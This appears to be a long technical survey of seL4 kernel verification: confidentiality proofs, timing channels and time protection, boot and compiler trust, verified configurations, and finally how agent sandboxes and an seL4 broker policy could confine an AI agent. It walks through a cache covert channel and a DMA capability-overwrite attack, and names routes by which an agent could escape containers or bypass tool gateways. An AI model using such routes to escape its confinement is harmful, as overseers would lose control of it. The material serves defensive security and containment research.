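Integrity carries over easily from the abstract specification to the C code, but secrecy may not. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, using the example of a random-number generator whose specification states only that it returns some integer. A program that returns a secret password as an integer meets this specification, because refinement allows the code to make any choice the specification leaves open, including one based on a secret.

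Murray and colleagues therefore required a specification that leaves no choice open if a program could observe the outcome. seL4's specification did not meet this requirement, because in several places such a choice depended, in the C code, on data missing from the specification. The team added the missing detail and repaired the earlier proofs. Nonleakage then carried over to the C code.

The theorem covers only what the hardware model contains. Murray and colleagues warned that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still succeed even though the registers leaked information. This became a practical issue on 64-bit Arm processors, where the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in physical registers from one program to the next. Barry (2026) reported that these registers required new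 proof techniques. Proofcraft has since completed the confidentiality proof for that architecture, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

### The required configuration

The theorem holds only for a single processor core and a system set up in a particular way:

| Requirement | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partitions run in a fixed order for fixed times | The choice of the next partition could otherwise carry information | The processor idles if a partition has nothing to do |
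| Only the timer can interrupt | The kernel does not keep different partitions' interrupts apart | Device drivers must keep checking their devices |
| A spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, stored where no partition can reach it | Deleting an object's last capability destroys the object, which others may notice | Connections between partitions are permanent |
| No transfer of capabilities between partitions | Authority confinement depends on it | Setup must provide every connection in advance |
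| Devices cannot access memory directly | The hardware model leaves such access out | The processor must move the data itself |

Suppose that two seL4 partitions, A and B, both hold a capability for the same object. When A deletes its capability, the kernel destroys the object only if B has already deleted its own. A may notice the difference and so learn whether B had deleted its capability. Keeping a spare copy of the capability prevents this, because neither partition then deletes the last one.

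Inside a partition, programs can still create objects, exchange capabilities and send ordinary messages, and a partition can hold a whole copy of Linux.

The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months, of which 2 went to adding the fixed schedule, 23 to making the specification more precise and 26 to the security proof, which has 27,756 lines. The fixed schedule was the only change to the C code apart from a minor one that simplified verification. The team found several possible leaks during the proof, but closed them by restricting the configuration or making the specification more precise.

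### Sending a bit through a cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Two programs that take turns on one processor normally share its caches, even if they share no ordinary memory. Suppose that a cache has four lines, that reading a line takes 2 cycles if it is in the cache and 20 if it is not, and that a confined program, the Trojan, wants to send one bit to another program, the spy:

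1. The spy reads four lines of its own memory, which fill the cache.
2. The kernel switches to the Trojan. To send a 1, the Trojan reads four lines of its own memory, which replace the spy's. To send a 0, it reads nothing.
3. The kernel switches back to the spy, which reads its four lines again and times itself. If this takes 8 cycles, the bit is 0. If it takes 80, the bit is 1.

The Trojan could send more information by replacing only some of the lines, since each replaced line adds 18 cycles. This technique, called prime-and-probe, resembles the KeyKOS channel in which a program tests whether a shared page is already in memory, but it does not require a shared page.

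The 2013 theorem does not rule this out, because its model has no caches and the model's only clock counts timer ticks. In the model, the spy reads the same data in step 3 whichever bit the Trojan sends. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, acknowledges that real hardware has channels that the model leaves out. A partition can also delay the next one by making a kernel call just before its own time runs out.

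These channels can be fast. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, measured 1.6 bits per round through the data cache of CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor. If each program runs for a millisecond at a time, a Trojan could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than 320 milliseconds. A Trojan can also signal through other hardware that stores traces of recent activity, such as the branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next. The Trojan need not be malicious code, because attacks such as Spectre can make a harmless program send the signal.

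### Time protection

In 2013 Murray and colleagues thought that on modern hardware the best one could do was make timing channels slower. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, aimed to close them. They added five measures to an experimental version of seL4:

- **Flushing.** When switching partitions, the kernel clears the small caches and other records of recent activity inside the processor core.
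- **Separate kernels.** Each partition has its own copy of the kernel's code and of nearly all its data.
- **Predictable sharing.** The kernel accesses the little data that its copies still share in a fixed way.
- **Padding.** The kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition, because the duration of a flush depends on what the last one did.
- **Separate interrupts.** While a partition runs, only the timer and its own devices can interrupt it.

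The larger caches take too long to flush, so the kernel divides them by a method called colouring. A page's address determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. The number of colours is the size of the cache divided by the page size and by the number of places where the cache can put a given line. The Arm processor that Ge and colleagues tested has a 1-megabyte cache, 4-kilobyte pages and 16 places for each line, which gives 16 colours. If two partitions get eight colours each, neither can push the other's data out of that cache.

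On seL4, colouring the programs' memory also colours most of the kernel's, because programs supply the memory for kernel objects. But the kernel's code remained a channel, and a Trojan could send 395 bits per second through it by choosing which kernel calls to make while a spy watched the same part of the cache. Separate kernels reduced the leak from 0.79 to 0.0006 bits per round.

Ge and colleagues estimated how much a spy learned per round on average, in thousandths of a bit. Noise makes even a closed channel seem to leak a little, so they also calculated the highest reading that noise alone would plausibly produce:

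| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, address-translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| x86, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The only sizeable leak left was through the x86 second-level cache. Ge and colleagues attributed it to the prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it. When they disabled the prefetcher, the measured leak fell to 6.4, still above the noise limit of 4.1.

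The protection had little effect on speed. In tests that switched between benchmark programs and an attacker every 10 milliseconds, the programs ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster with all the measures in place than without protection. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. Passing messages between programs took about 14% more cycles on Arm but hardly any more on x86.

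### An instruction to clear the processor

The x86 and Arm processors in these tests had no way to clear everything that affects timing. Wistoff and colleagues therefore added an instruction, fence.t, to CVA6. They compared several versions by measuring the leak through one configuration of its data cache, again in thousandths of a bit:

| What happens at each switch | Leak | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|
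| Nothing | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| The kernel fills the cache using existing instructions | 1,165 | 0.5 |
| fence.t clears the caches and branch predictors | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| fence.t also clears other parts known to affect timing | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| fence.t clears everything except what programs need to continue | 21.9 | 27.8 |

The second version of fence.t usually performed better than its figure, but a leak occasionally reappeared because the parts did not all reset at the same moment. Part of the trouble with the first version was the pseudo-random number generator that chose which cache line to replace. It is not normally thought of as storage, but its state depended on earlier activity. With the last version, designers do not need to find every such part. Across ten tests of it, only one reading exceeded the noise limit, by 0.1 thousandths of a bit.

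Clearing without padding made the leak worse for one type of cache. The processor had to save modified data before clearing the cache, so a Trojan could control how long the switch took and send nearly 8 bits per round. With padding, fence.t used about 2% of processor time at a thousand switches per second.

CVA6 executes instructions in order, while faster processors rearrange them. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the method to OpenC910, a commercial design that rearranges instructions. Such a processor keeps a table of where each register's contents are. The table affects timing, but the processor cannot simply erase it, so they had the software save the registers to memory before the erasure and restore them afterwards. This closed the three channels they measured and slowed benchmarks by 1.0% on average.

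### Proving something about time without knowing any times

Measurements cannot show that no leak exists, since a better attack might find one. Heiser, Klein and Murray argued in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that a proof does not require knowing exactly how long each instruction takes. Manufacturers do not publish these times, which had made a proof seem out of reach.

In the cache example, let f(c) be the time the spy needs to read its four lines when the cache contains c. If the kernel always resets the cache to the same contents c₀ before the spy runs, the spy needs f(c₀) cycles whether the Trojan sent a 0 or a 1. A proof about timing can therefore rely on what the hardware stores, without knowing f. If the cache is divided by colouring, it is enough that the Trojan cannot change the spy's part. The kernel must also start the spy at the same time in both runs, which padding ensures.

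The argument leaves out hardware that two partitions use at once. A Trojan on one core can slow down a spy on another by using the memory bus heavily, and a kernel cannot flush or colour a bus. Heiser and colleagues also excluded signals through heat, power use and sound. Shapiro's view that data cannot be absolutely confined still holds for these excluded channels, though time protection is an answer to it for the rest.

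Buckley and colleagues found the argument harder to turn into a proof than it looked, because a cache's contents depend on the order in which programs access memory. Compilers and processors may change that order, so the specification cannot state it. The researchers replaced the exact sequence with the set of all addresses the kernel might access. If the set is {1, 2}, for example, the hardware might read 1 and then write 2, do the reverse, or access one address repeatedly. The proof covers every such sequence, provided the choice between them does not depend on another partition's secrets.

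Their machine-checked theorem shows that adding caches and a clock to a kernel model introduces no leak if the model satisfies a version of the 2013 secrecy condition, touches only the running partition's addresses and switches partitions correctly. The theorem also assumes that the hardware flushes, divides and waits as it should. It covers only one core and partitions that do not communicate. As of 2023, nobody had proved that seL4 meets the conditions.

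The work still exposed a mistake in the original design. Ge and colleagues had tried to make the shared kernel data predictable by loading it into the cache at every switch. Buckley and colleagues showed that loading the data does not put the cache in a known state unless one knows exactly how the cache chooses lines to replace. They concluded that the kernel could avoid the problem by reducing the shared data to a few items that it always accesses in the same order.

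### Time protection in 2025 and 2026

By September 2026, seL4's C code had been proved free of leaks through storage, but time protection was still supported only by a conditional theorem about models and by measurements on particular processors. In a talk that month, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) explained why progress had been slow. Many existing proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing in the model. Recording each touched address violates that assumption, and more than 685 proofs remained broken even after the team had repaired others. A new approach to the C code has removed the main cause of the breakage, according to Sison's summary of the talk, but verification is still under way. In a 2025 thesis, *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*, Liang worked on one of the missing steps, which is to show that the C code stays within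 a partition's addresses if the more abstract version does.

The proofs also need the padding to cover the slowest possible switch, because any extra delay becomes a signal. In July 2026, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues were still redoing the analysis of the kernel's longest possible running times (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026).

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that Cheshire, a research platform based on CVA6, now has fence.t, built-in padding and a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush separately. *Granite* (2026) offers a method for proving that a processor's design lets only listed events affect timing. This helps programs that keep secrets out of those events, but a Trojan could cause the events on purpose.

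Partitions that communicate are the next difficulty. The 2013 theorem allows partition A to signal partition B without learning anything in return, but only because its model ignores time. On a real processor, the kernel may take longer to deliver the signal depending on what B has been doing, so A can learn about B by timing its own call. Buckley and colleagues pointed out that padding the call would not be enough, because the kernel's work on B's behalf also leaves traces in the caches that A uses next. The seL4 team has implemented new communication mechanisms on Cheshire meant to prevent these leaks, and plans to verify them after the proof for fully isolated partitions.

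## From the theorem to a running machine, 2010 to 2026

The seL4 theorems guarantee limits on what programs can do on a real computer only if the capabilities start out where the policy requires, the machine code does what the C code does, and the processor, boot code and devices behave as the proofs assume. Any trusted component also needs its own proof. Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012), in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, built a framework in Isabelle that states all the theorems needed to prove a property of a whole system and combines them into one proof.

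### From a description to a starting state

After booting, seL4 gives its first program full rights over all remaining memory and devices. In Elkaduwe's example, isolation depended on that program deleting the correct capabilities after setup. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that even a modest system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so mistakes in setup are a serious risk.

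Developers can write down the intended result in a language called capDL. A description lists the kernel objects and the capabilities that each one holds. In simplified form, part of a description might be:

| Held by | Slot | Capability for | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 1 | Request endpoint | Send |
| Client | 2 | Shared page | Read, write |
| Server | 1 | Request endpoint | Receive |
| Server | 2 | Shared page | Read, write |
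| Server | 3 | Server's private page | Read, write |

The analyst can treat this description as a kernel state and compare it with the policy by turning each row into an arrow between labels. If a typing error had given the client a capability for the server's private page, the analyst would find it before the machine ran. If the description complies with the policy, authority confinement ensures that every later state does too.

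Few people need to write capDL by hand. CAmkES, a framework for building systems on seL4, generates both the capDL and the code that carries messages from a description of components and their connections. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, recommends a simpler successor, the Microkit. Both require the designer to fix all components and channels in advance, which suits theorems about a fixed policy.

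The initialiser, the first program to run after boot, turns the description into a running system by retyping untyped memory into the listed objects, filling their slots and starting the threads. On 32-bit Arm, a machine-checked proof shows that the resulting state conforms to the description; without this proof, users have to trust the initialiser. If the description also fits the policy, the starting state refines the policy, as the integrity and authority confinement theorems require.

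The project's page *seL4 Proofs* explains that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads, so threads that must keep secrets from each other also need to be in different domains.

### From C to machine code

A compiler, usually GCC, translates the C code into machine code. GCC is hundreds of thousands of lines long, and Heiser (2026) considers it likely to contain bugs in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*. Even a correct compiler may give the code a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof, because C does not define every case. For example, C does not define what happens when a signed integer grows too large for its type, so a compiler may delete a test of whether `x + 1` is less than `x`.

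The seL4 team's solution, translation validation, checks the compiler's output instead of the compiler. An automatic tool compares the compiled kernel with the meaning that the correctness proof gives to the C code. For example, if the compiler replaces a multiplication by 8 with a shift of three binary places, the tool has to prove that the two give the same result for every value the variable can have. If the compiler makes a mistake, this proof fails. According to Trustworthy Systems, users who compile the kernel with moderate optimisation then don't need to trust the compiler or the linker.

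The danger is real. The July 2026 release fixed a case in which GCC 14.2 miscompiled a system call, seL4_Yield, on RISC-V.

### Processor and boot code

The project's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* lists what the proofs assume to be correct: a little assembly code, the hardware, the kernel's management of caches and address translation, and the boot code. Formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets exist, but Heiser points out that nothing guarantees a particular chip follows them. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. If those bits belong to a capability, the program may change rights that the kernel would not have let it change.

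Processor designs can also have flaws. In 2018, *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* added defences on x86 against Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit how processors run instructions before knowing whether they should.

Firmware and a boot loader run before the kernel, and either could alter the kernel or the initial capabilities. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix might take months to reach machines in use. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports a flaw in Caliptra, an open hardware security module, that let an attacker replace firmware after the module had checked it but before it loaded.

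Developers can reduce the amount of startup code they trust. According to *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC replaced EDK II and a standard boot loader with a minimal boot loader in its seL4 virtual machines. At the same meeting, Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality proposed moving decisions about memory and initial capabilities out of the kernel's boot code. This would make it easier to specify the state the kernel expects at startup.

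### A device that bypasses the kernel

The processor's memory-management unit checks every memory access a program makes. But many devices use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. Suppose an attacker controls the driver for a network card. The driver is allowed to use the card's control registers and one page of memory, at address 5000, which holds incoming packets. Address 9000 is in one of the kernel's capability tables.

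1. The driver tells the card to store the next packet at address 9000.
2. An accomplice sends a packet whose bytes have the form of a capability for another component's private page.
3. The card writes the packet into the capability table.
4. The driver uses its new capability, and the kernel accepts it as genuine.

The kernel follows its specification throughout the attack. The attack does not contradict the theorems, because their hardware model assumes that DMA is off or that the devices using it are trusted. In the secure access controller, an untrusted router operates network cards, so the theorems alone do not rule out that an attacker who controls the router could overwrite the rest of the system through a card.

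An IOMMU closes this route. It sits between the devices and memory and holds a table of the addresses each device may access. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick and Klein) describes how seL4 can use an IOMMU to confine a driver together with its device. If the table lists only the page at address 5000 for the card, the IOMMU blocks the write in step 3.

But the proofs do not yet cover this protection. seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes the IOMMU into account, and in September 2026 Trustworthy Systems was still working on a clean model for it. Until the proofs cover it, a designer who uses DMA must trust either the unverified IOMMU support or the driver and its device.

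### What is proved for each processor

The proofs apply to particular combinations of processor and kernel options. The table combines the project's list with later announcements by Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the verification. "No" means neither source lists a completed proof.

| Configuration | Correctness of C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code | Initialiser |
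|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Started |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | See below | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Real-time, 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Real-time, Arm | In progress | No | No | No | No |
| Multicore | In progress | No | No | No | No |

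A hypervisor runs whole operating systems in virtual machines. The 64-bit Arm configuration also includes this feature.

*The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates the machine-code proof for RISC-V to May 2021, but the seL4 project's current list mentions a machine-code proof only for 32-bit Arm. The seL4 Foundation is funding work by the firm Colias Group to strengthen and extend the tool that produces these proofs.

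Even on 32-bit Arm, seL4 has every proof only with certain options. With floating-point support, for example, only the correctness proof is listed. seL4's *Development Roadmap* reports that verification support now exists for all Arm platforms, and that the wider project to automate such work is scheduled to end in the third quarter of 2027.

All the completed proofs are for one processor core. They treat each kernel call as running alone, but on a multicore machine two cores may run kernel code at the same time and interfere with each other. In *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024) therefore added "only when running on a single core" to the claim that seL4 is the most highly assured kernel.

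seL4's existing multicore version uses a lock to keep all but one core out of the kernel. Measurements presented in 2026 found that it can add around 50% to the cost of critical operations. The version that Proofcraft is verifying instead runs a separate kernel on each core, and the roadmap gives the third quarter of 2028 for completion. Concurrent kernels are not beyond the reach of proof, since Klein and colleagues cite CertiKOS, a framework for verified concurrent kernels from 2016.

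The real-time configuration can limit how much processor time each thread uses. In Heiser's example, a control loop needs 20 milliseconds in every 100, and a network driver must be able to interrupt it. Limiting the driver to 2 microseconds in every 10 holds it to 20% of the processor's time, which leaves enough for the loop. Proofcraft completed the first correctness proof for this configuration in June 2026, on RISC-V, and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

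In the same month, Proofcraft relaxed the confidentiality theorem's requirement that developers compile a single fixed schedule into the kernel. A running system can now switch between fixed schedules, for instance from long turns while virtual machines start to shorter turns afterwards.

### Defects inside and outside the proofs

According to *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. This is despite frequent testing and more than a decade of use, which now includes NIO's electric cars. The project compiled this record itself, but the code and proofs are public. The same page reports small defects in every class of unverified code.

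The release notes for *seL4 Version 13.0.0* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0* (2026) describe some of them:

| Fixed in | Defect | Does it affect verified configurations? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | An interrupt for a virtual processor could crash the kernel on multicore Arm | No |
| November 2025 | Creating several virtual processors from one untyped region could crash the kernel on x86 | No |
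| July 2026 | A virtual machine and its monitor could together run their own code in the kernel on x86 | No |
| July 2026 | A cache operation could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm | Yes |
| July 2026 | One virtual machine could overwrite a processor register used by another on Arm | Yes |

The cache defect was present in every earlier version. A thread could map a page of memory, remove the page table that made it accessible, and keep its capability for the page. If the thread then asked the kernel to perform a cache operation on that page, the kernel used an address that was no longer mapped, and the whole system stopped. The correctness proof had not revealed the defect because it assumes that cache operations work. These operations worked only if the page was still mapped, and the kernel did not check that it was.

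A program with the right capabilities could therefore crash a verified kernel. Systems built with CAmkES or the Microkit do not give their components these capabilities, but any component that held untyped memory could have created a thread with them.

Some of the other faults fixed in July were found during the real-time proofs. The next major release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. The defects support Klein and colleagues' view that verification helps show where to concentrate review and testing. In seL4, that means code such as the cache operations, which all the proofs depend on but do not cover.

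### The helicopter trials

The main field test came from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but can carry a safety pilot. In 2013 penetration testers attacked the original version, which Boeing had designed for safety rather than security. They gained enough control to crash or divert it anywhere they chose.

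The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The programme also built a research quadcopter with the same basic structure. Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of its rebuilt mission computer, with these components on seL4:

| Component | Task | Connected to |
|---|---|---|
| Linux virtual machine | Camera, Wi-Fi and older software | Cryptography component |
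| Radio driver | Sends and receives encrypted messages | Cryptography component |
| Cryptography component | Checks commands and holds the keys | All the others |
| Network driver | Passes messages to the flight computer | Cryptography component |

An attacker who controls all of Linux can send messages to the cryptography component but cannot read its keys or reach the flight computer directly. The design relies on that component to forward only authenticated commands. It also assumes that nobody can break the encryption and does not try to prevent radio jamming.

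Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter. In February 2017 it flew a routine mission from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while under attack from inside its own mission computer. The attackers used malicious camera software and a virus introduced during maintenance from a compromised USB stick. They took over some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the pilot never touched the controls.

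In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", a vehicle protected by seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

The 2017 result is impressive because the attackers started inside the machine. But the rebuild changed the kernel, how the system was divided into components, and how it handled commands, so the trial cannot show how much the proofs contributed. A well-designed system on an unverified kernel might have survived the same attacks. The reported outcome also concerns control of the aircraft, so it is stronger evidence of integrity than of secrecy. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that their tools did not yet prove the whole system secure.

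### Verified services

seL4 has no file system, network software or ordinary device drivers. These run as separate programs, and some have to be trusted for a particular security goal. Heiser notes that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. By this rule, a specification of 10 units costs 100 units of effort, while five separate ones of 2 units each cost 4 apiece, or 20 in total. This is optimistic, because the smaller specifications also have to describe how the parts interact.

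LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 at UNSW Sydney, follows this approach. Most components in its example system for a shop till have fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote one of its Ethernet drivers in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. The UNSW group expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

Other work presented in 2026 shows that drivers remain difficult to verify. The company Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C, but replaced the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications. The proof also relied on a model of the device reconstructed from its datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and described extracting verified specifications from the hardware design.

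### Proofs written by AI

People wrote most of the seL4 proofs by hand. Not counting reusable tools, the original correctness proof took 11 person-years, about one person-year for every 800 lines of C, and each line of C needed about 24 lines of proof. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines, 900 times that of the original seL4 proof. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

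Length is a poor measure of difficulty, and the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that a whole kernel matches a complete specification, whereas Claude proved selected security properties of libraries. But the results show that the labour of writing proofs need no longer limit how much systems code people verify. A checking program accepts only valid steps, so nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proof, though people still have to read the theorems and decide whether the assumptions fit the machine. The cache defect shows how an error there can survive a correct proof.

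AI can also test confinement systems that lack such proofs. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel after a checker accepts them as safe. Antipov reports that Claude, using informal correctness arguments, found more than a hundred cases in which the checker's reasoning was unsound. In one, the checker used the rule that a certain pointer is never zero, but applied it to a comparison of only 32 bits. A non-zero 64-bit pointer can have 32 bits that are all zero, so the checker accepted a dangerous memory access. The flaw dated from 2020 and let local users gain extra privileges.

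The seL4 community is also starting to use AI to build systems. At the 2026 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University presented an extension of HAMR, a development framework for seL4. In the extension, AI agents write models, component code and the contracts that the components must satisfy, then test and verify the result. At specified points in the workflow, people review the design and check that the stated properties are the ones they want.

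## A bound worked out for an AI component, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running code or sending an email, and other software carries them out. If an agent runs as a component on seL4, the integrity and authority confinement theorems limit what it can change and which rights it can obtain, as they do for any other program. The best-known proposals for proofs about AI are much more ambitious.

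### Proposals and their critics

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets human requirements, and that no other path guarantees control. They reasoned that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so a proof that rules out the harmful actions would hold against any AI. Even if nobody understands how an AI works, people could require it to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. They also held that precise formal models of physical, digital and social systems are possible.

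In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings with a formal specification of safety, then seek a proof that the AI meets the specification. They pointed out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argued that developers should have to show that an AI is safe if it exceeds certain levels of risk or capability.

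Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this addressed only software faults, not the other ways the landing could fail. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 80% of the risk in a Mars mission to causes other than software.

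Dickson thought the threats that most worry safety researchers would be even harder to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such models before it was too late. AI has since greatly reduced the effort needed to prove things about software, as Anthropic's work on open-source libraries shows, but this progress does not provide a model of the human body.

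A commenter on Dickson's essay found the criticism somewhat reasonable for Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, but unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues. The commenter pointed to narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker considered proofs about biology far beyond present science but broadly favoured using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

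Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human capability. Their result concerns what an AI asserts, so it does not rule out a proof about which parts of a computer the AI can change.

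A limit on a component's rights is one of the narrower goals. It concerns only a kernel's code and data, so it needs no model of biology or society.

### How developers confine agents now

Most agents run on ordinary operating systems, and many run without confinement. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, based on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents do not run them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach.

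Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs but share the host machine's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for an agent to escape. For agents that run code they have written, it recommends either gVisor or Kata Containers. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Kata Containers uses small virtual machines with their own kernels.

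Other designs check what an agent is trying to do. *AgentKernel* (2026) leaves memory, devices and low-level isolation to an ordinary kernel. It adds a layer that controls which content may reach the model, how far to trust items in the agent's memory, and which tool actions to allow. It adds this layer because a kernel deals with files, processes and network connections, and has no representation of an agent's intentions or plans.

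*Governed MCP* (2026) puts a similar check inside a kernel written in Rust, at a gateway for the agent's tool calls. In a test of 59 paths, the gateway covered 43, and six system-call paths still had no check. A bug in the compiler that isolates the agent's code could also let an agent bypass the gateway. *Governed MCP* therefore recommends using a hypervisor against sophisticated attackers, and cites Guillotine, a 2025 proposal for isolating hostile AI agents in this way.

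*Containment Verification* (2026) comes closest to the seL4 theorems. It proves that an agentic framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions, enforces its rules for every action the AI could request. The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary output and, like the seL4 proofs, uses forward simulation. The framework's rules can refer to the content of an action, such as the address to which the agent wants to send a file, whereas a policy in the seL4 proofs can only state who may send messages through which endpoint. But the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the framework. If an agent can run its own code, something underneath the framework has to stop that code from bypassing it.

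None of these designs relies on a kernel with an integrity proof. The programme for the 2026 seL4 summit includes talks on satellites, on robots and on AI agents that write seL4 components, but none on using seL4 to contain an AI.

### The model and its actions

An agent has two processes that a designer might want to confine. One runs the model, computing each piece of output from billions of stored numbers called parameters. The other carries out the agent's actions, for example by running code the model has written.

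The process that runs the model is harder to confine, because large models need accelerators such as graphics processors. These normally read and write memory directly, and the theorems assume that no untrusted device does this. Giving the accelerator and its driver the AI's label would not help, because labels restrict only operations that go through the kernel, and the accelerator's writes bypass it. An IOMMU could block those writes, but the proofs do not yet cover it.

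The designer could instead trust the accelerator, its internal software and its driver. Verifying them would be a large project. Even for an Ethernet card, a much simpler device, Galois had to work from a model reconstructed from the datasheet.

Running the model without an accelerator avoids the problem but is slow. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. At 10 billion operations per second, a single processor core would take about 0.2 seconds per token for a model with 1 billion parameters, and more than three minutes for a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token. Using several cores would be faster, but the completed proofs cover only a single core.

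The process that carries out the actions is easier to confine because it usually needs only memory and processor time. It can contain a whole operating system. According to seL4's summit programme, LionsOS can now run Windows and desktop Linux in virtual machines on x86 processors, which would suit an agent that uses desktop programs. However, seL4 has no integrity proof for x86, though one would cover a Linux virtual machine on 64-bit Arm.

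Agents also need sandboxes that can be created and destroyed while the system runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for every session, because one that persists can carry material from one user to the next. Carrels, a prototype presented at the same summit, creates and destroys containers on seL4 at runtime. The component that does this has Everything over the containers, so it needs a separate proof, like the router manager in the secure access controller.

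A designer can therefore put a large model on a separate machine and use seL4 to confine the process that acts on its output. The theorems do not cover the model's own machine, which needs other protection. A small model can run on seL4 together with the process that acts on its output.

### A policy for an AI and a broker

Suppose that everything the AI controls on the seL4 machine has one label, AI. A second component, the broker, is a small trusted program that operates the network card. The AI sends a request, such as one for the text of a web page, through the request endpoint. The broker decides whether to fetch the text and, if it does, returns it through the reply endpoint. If the model runs on another machine, its output can arrive the same way.

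The two endpoints have labels of their own. The network card's control registers, the memory for its packets and its driver all have the broker's label. In the terms of the 2011 theorems, the policy is:

| From | Authority | To |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Send, Reset | Request endpoint |
| AI | Receive, Reset | Reply endpoint |
| Broker | Receive, Reset | Request endpoint |
| Broker | Send, Reset | Reply endpoint |
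| AI | Every type | AI |
| Broker | Every type | Broker |

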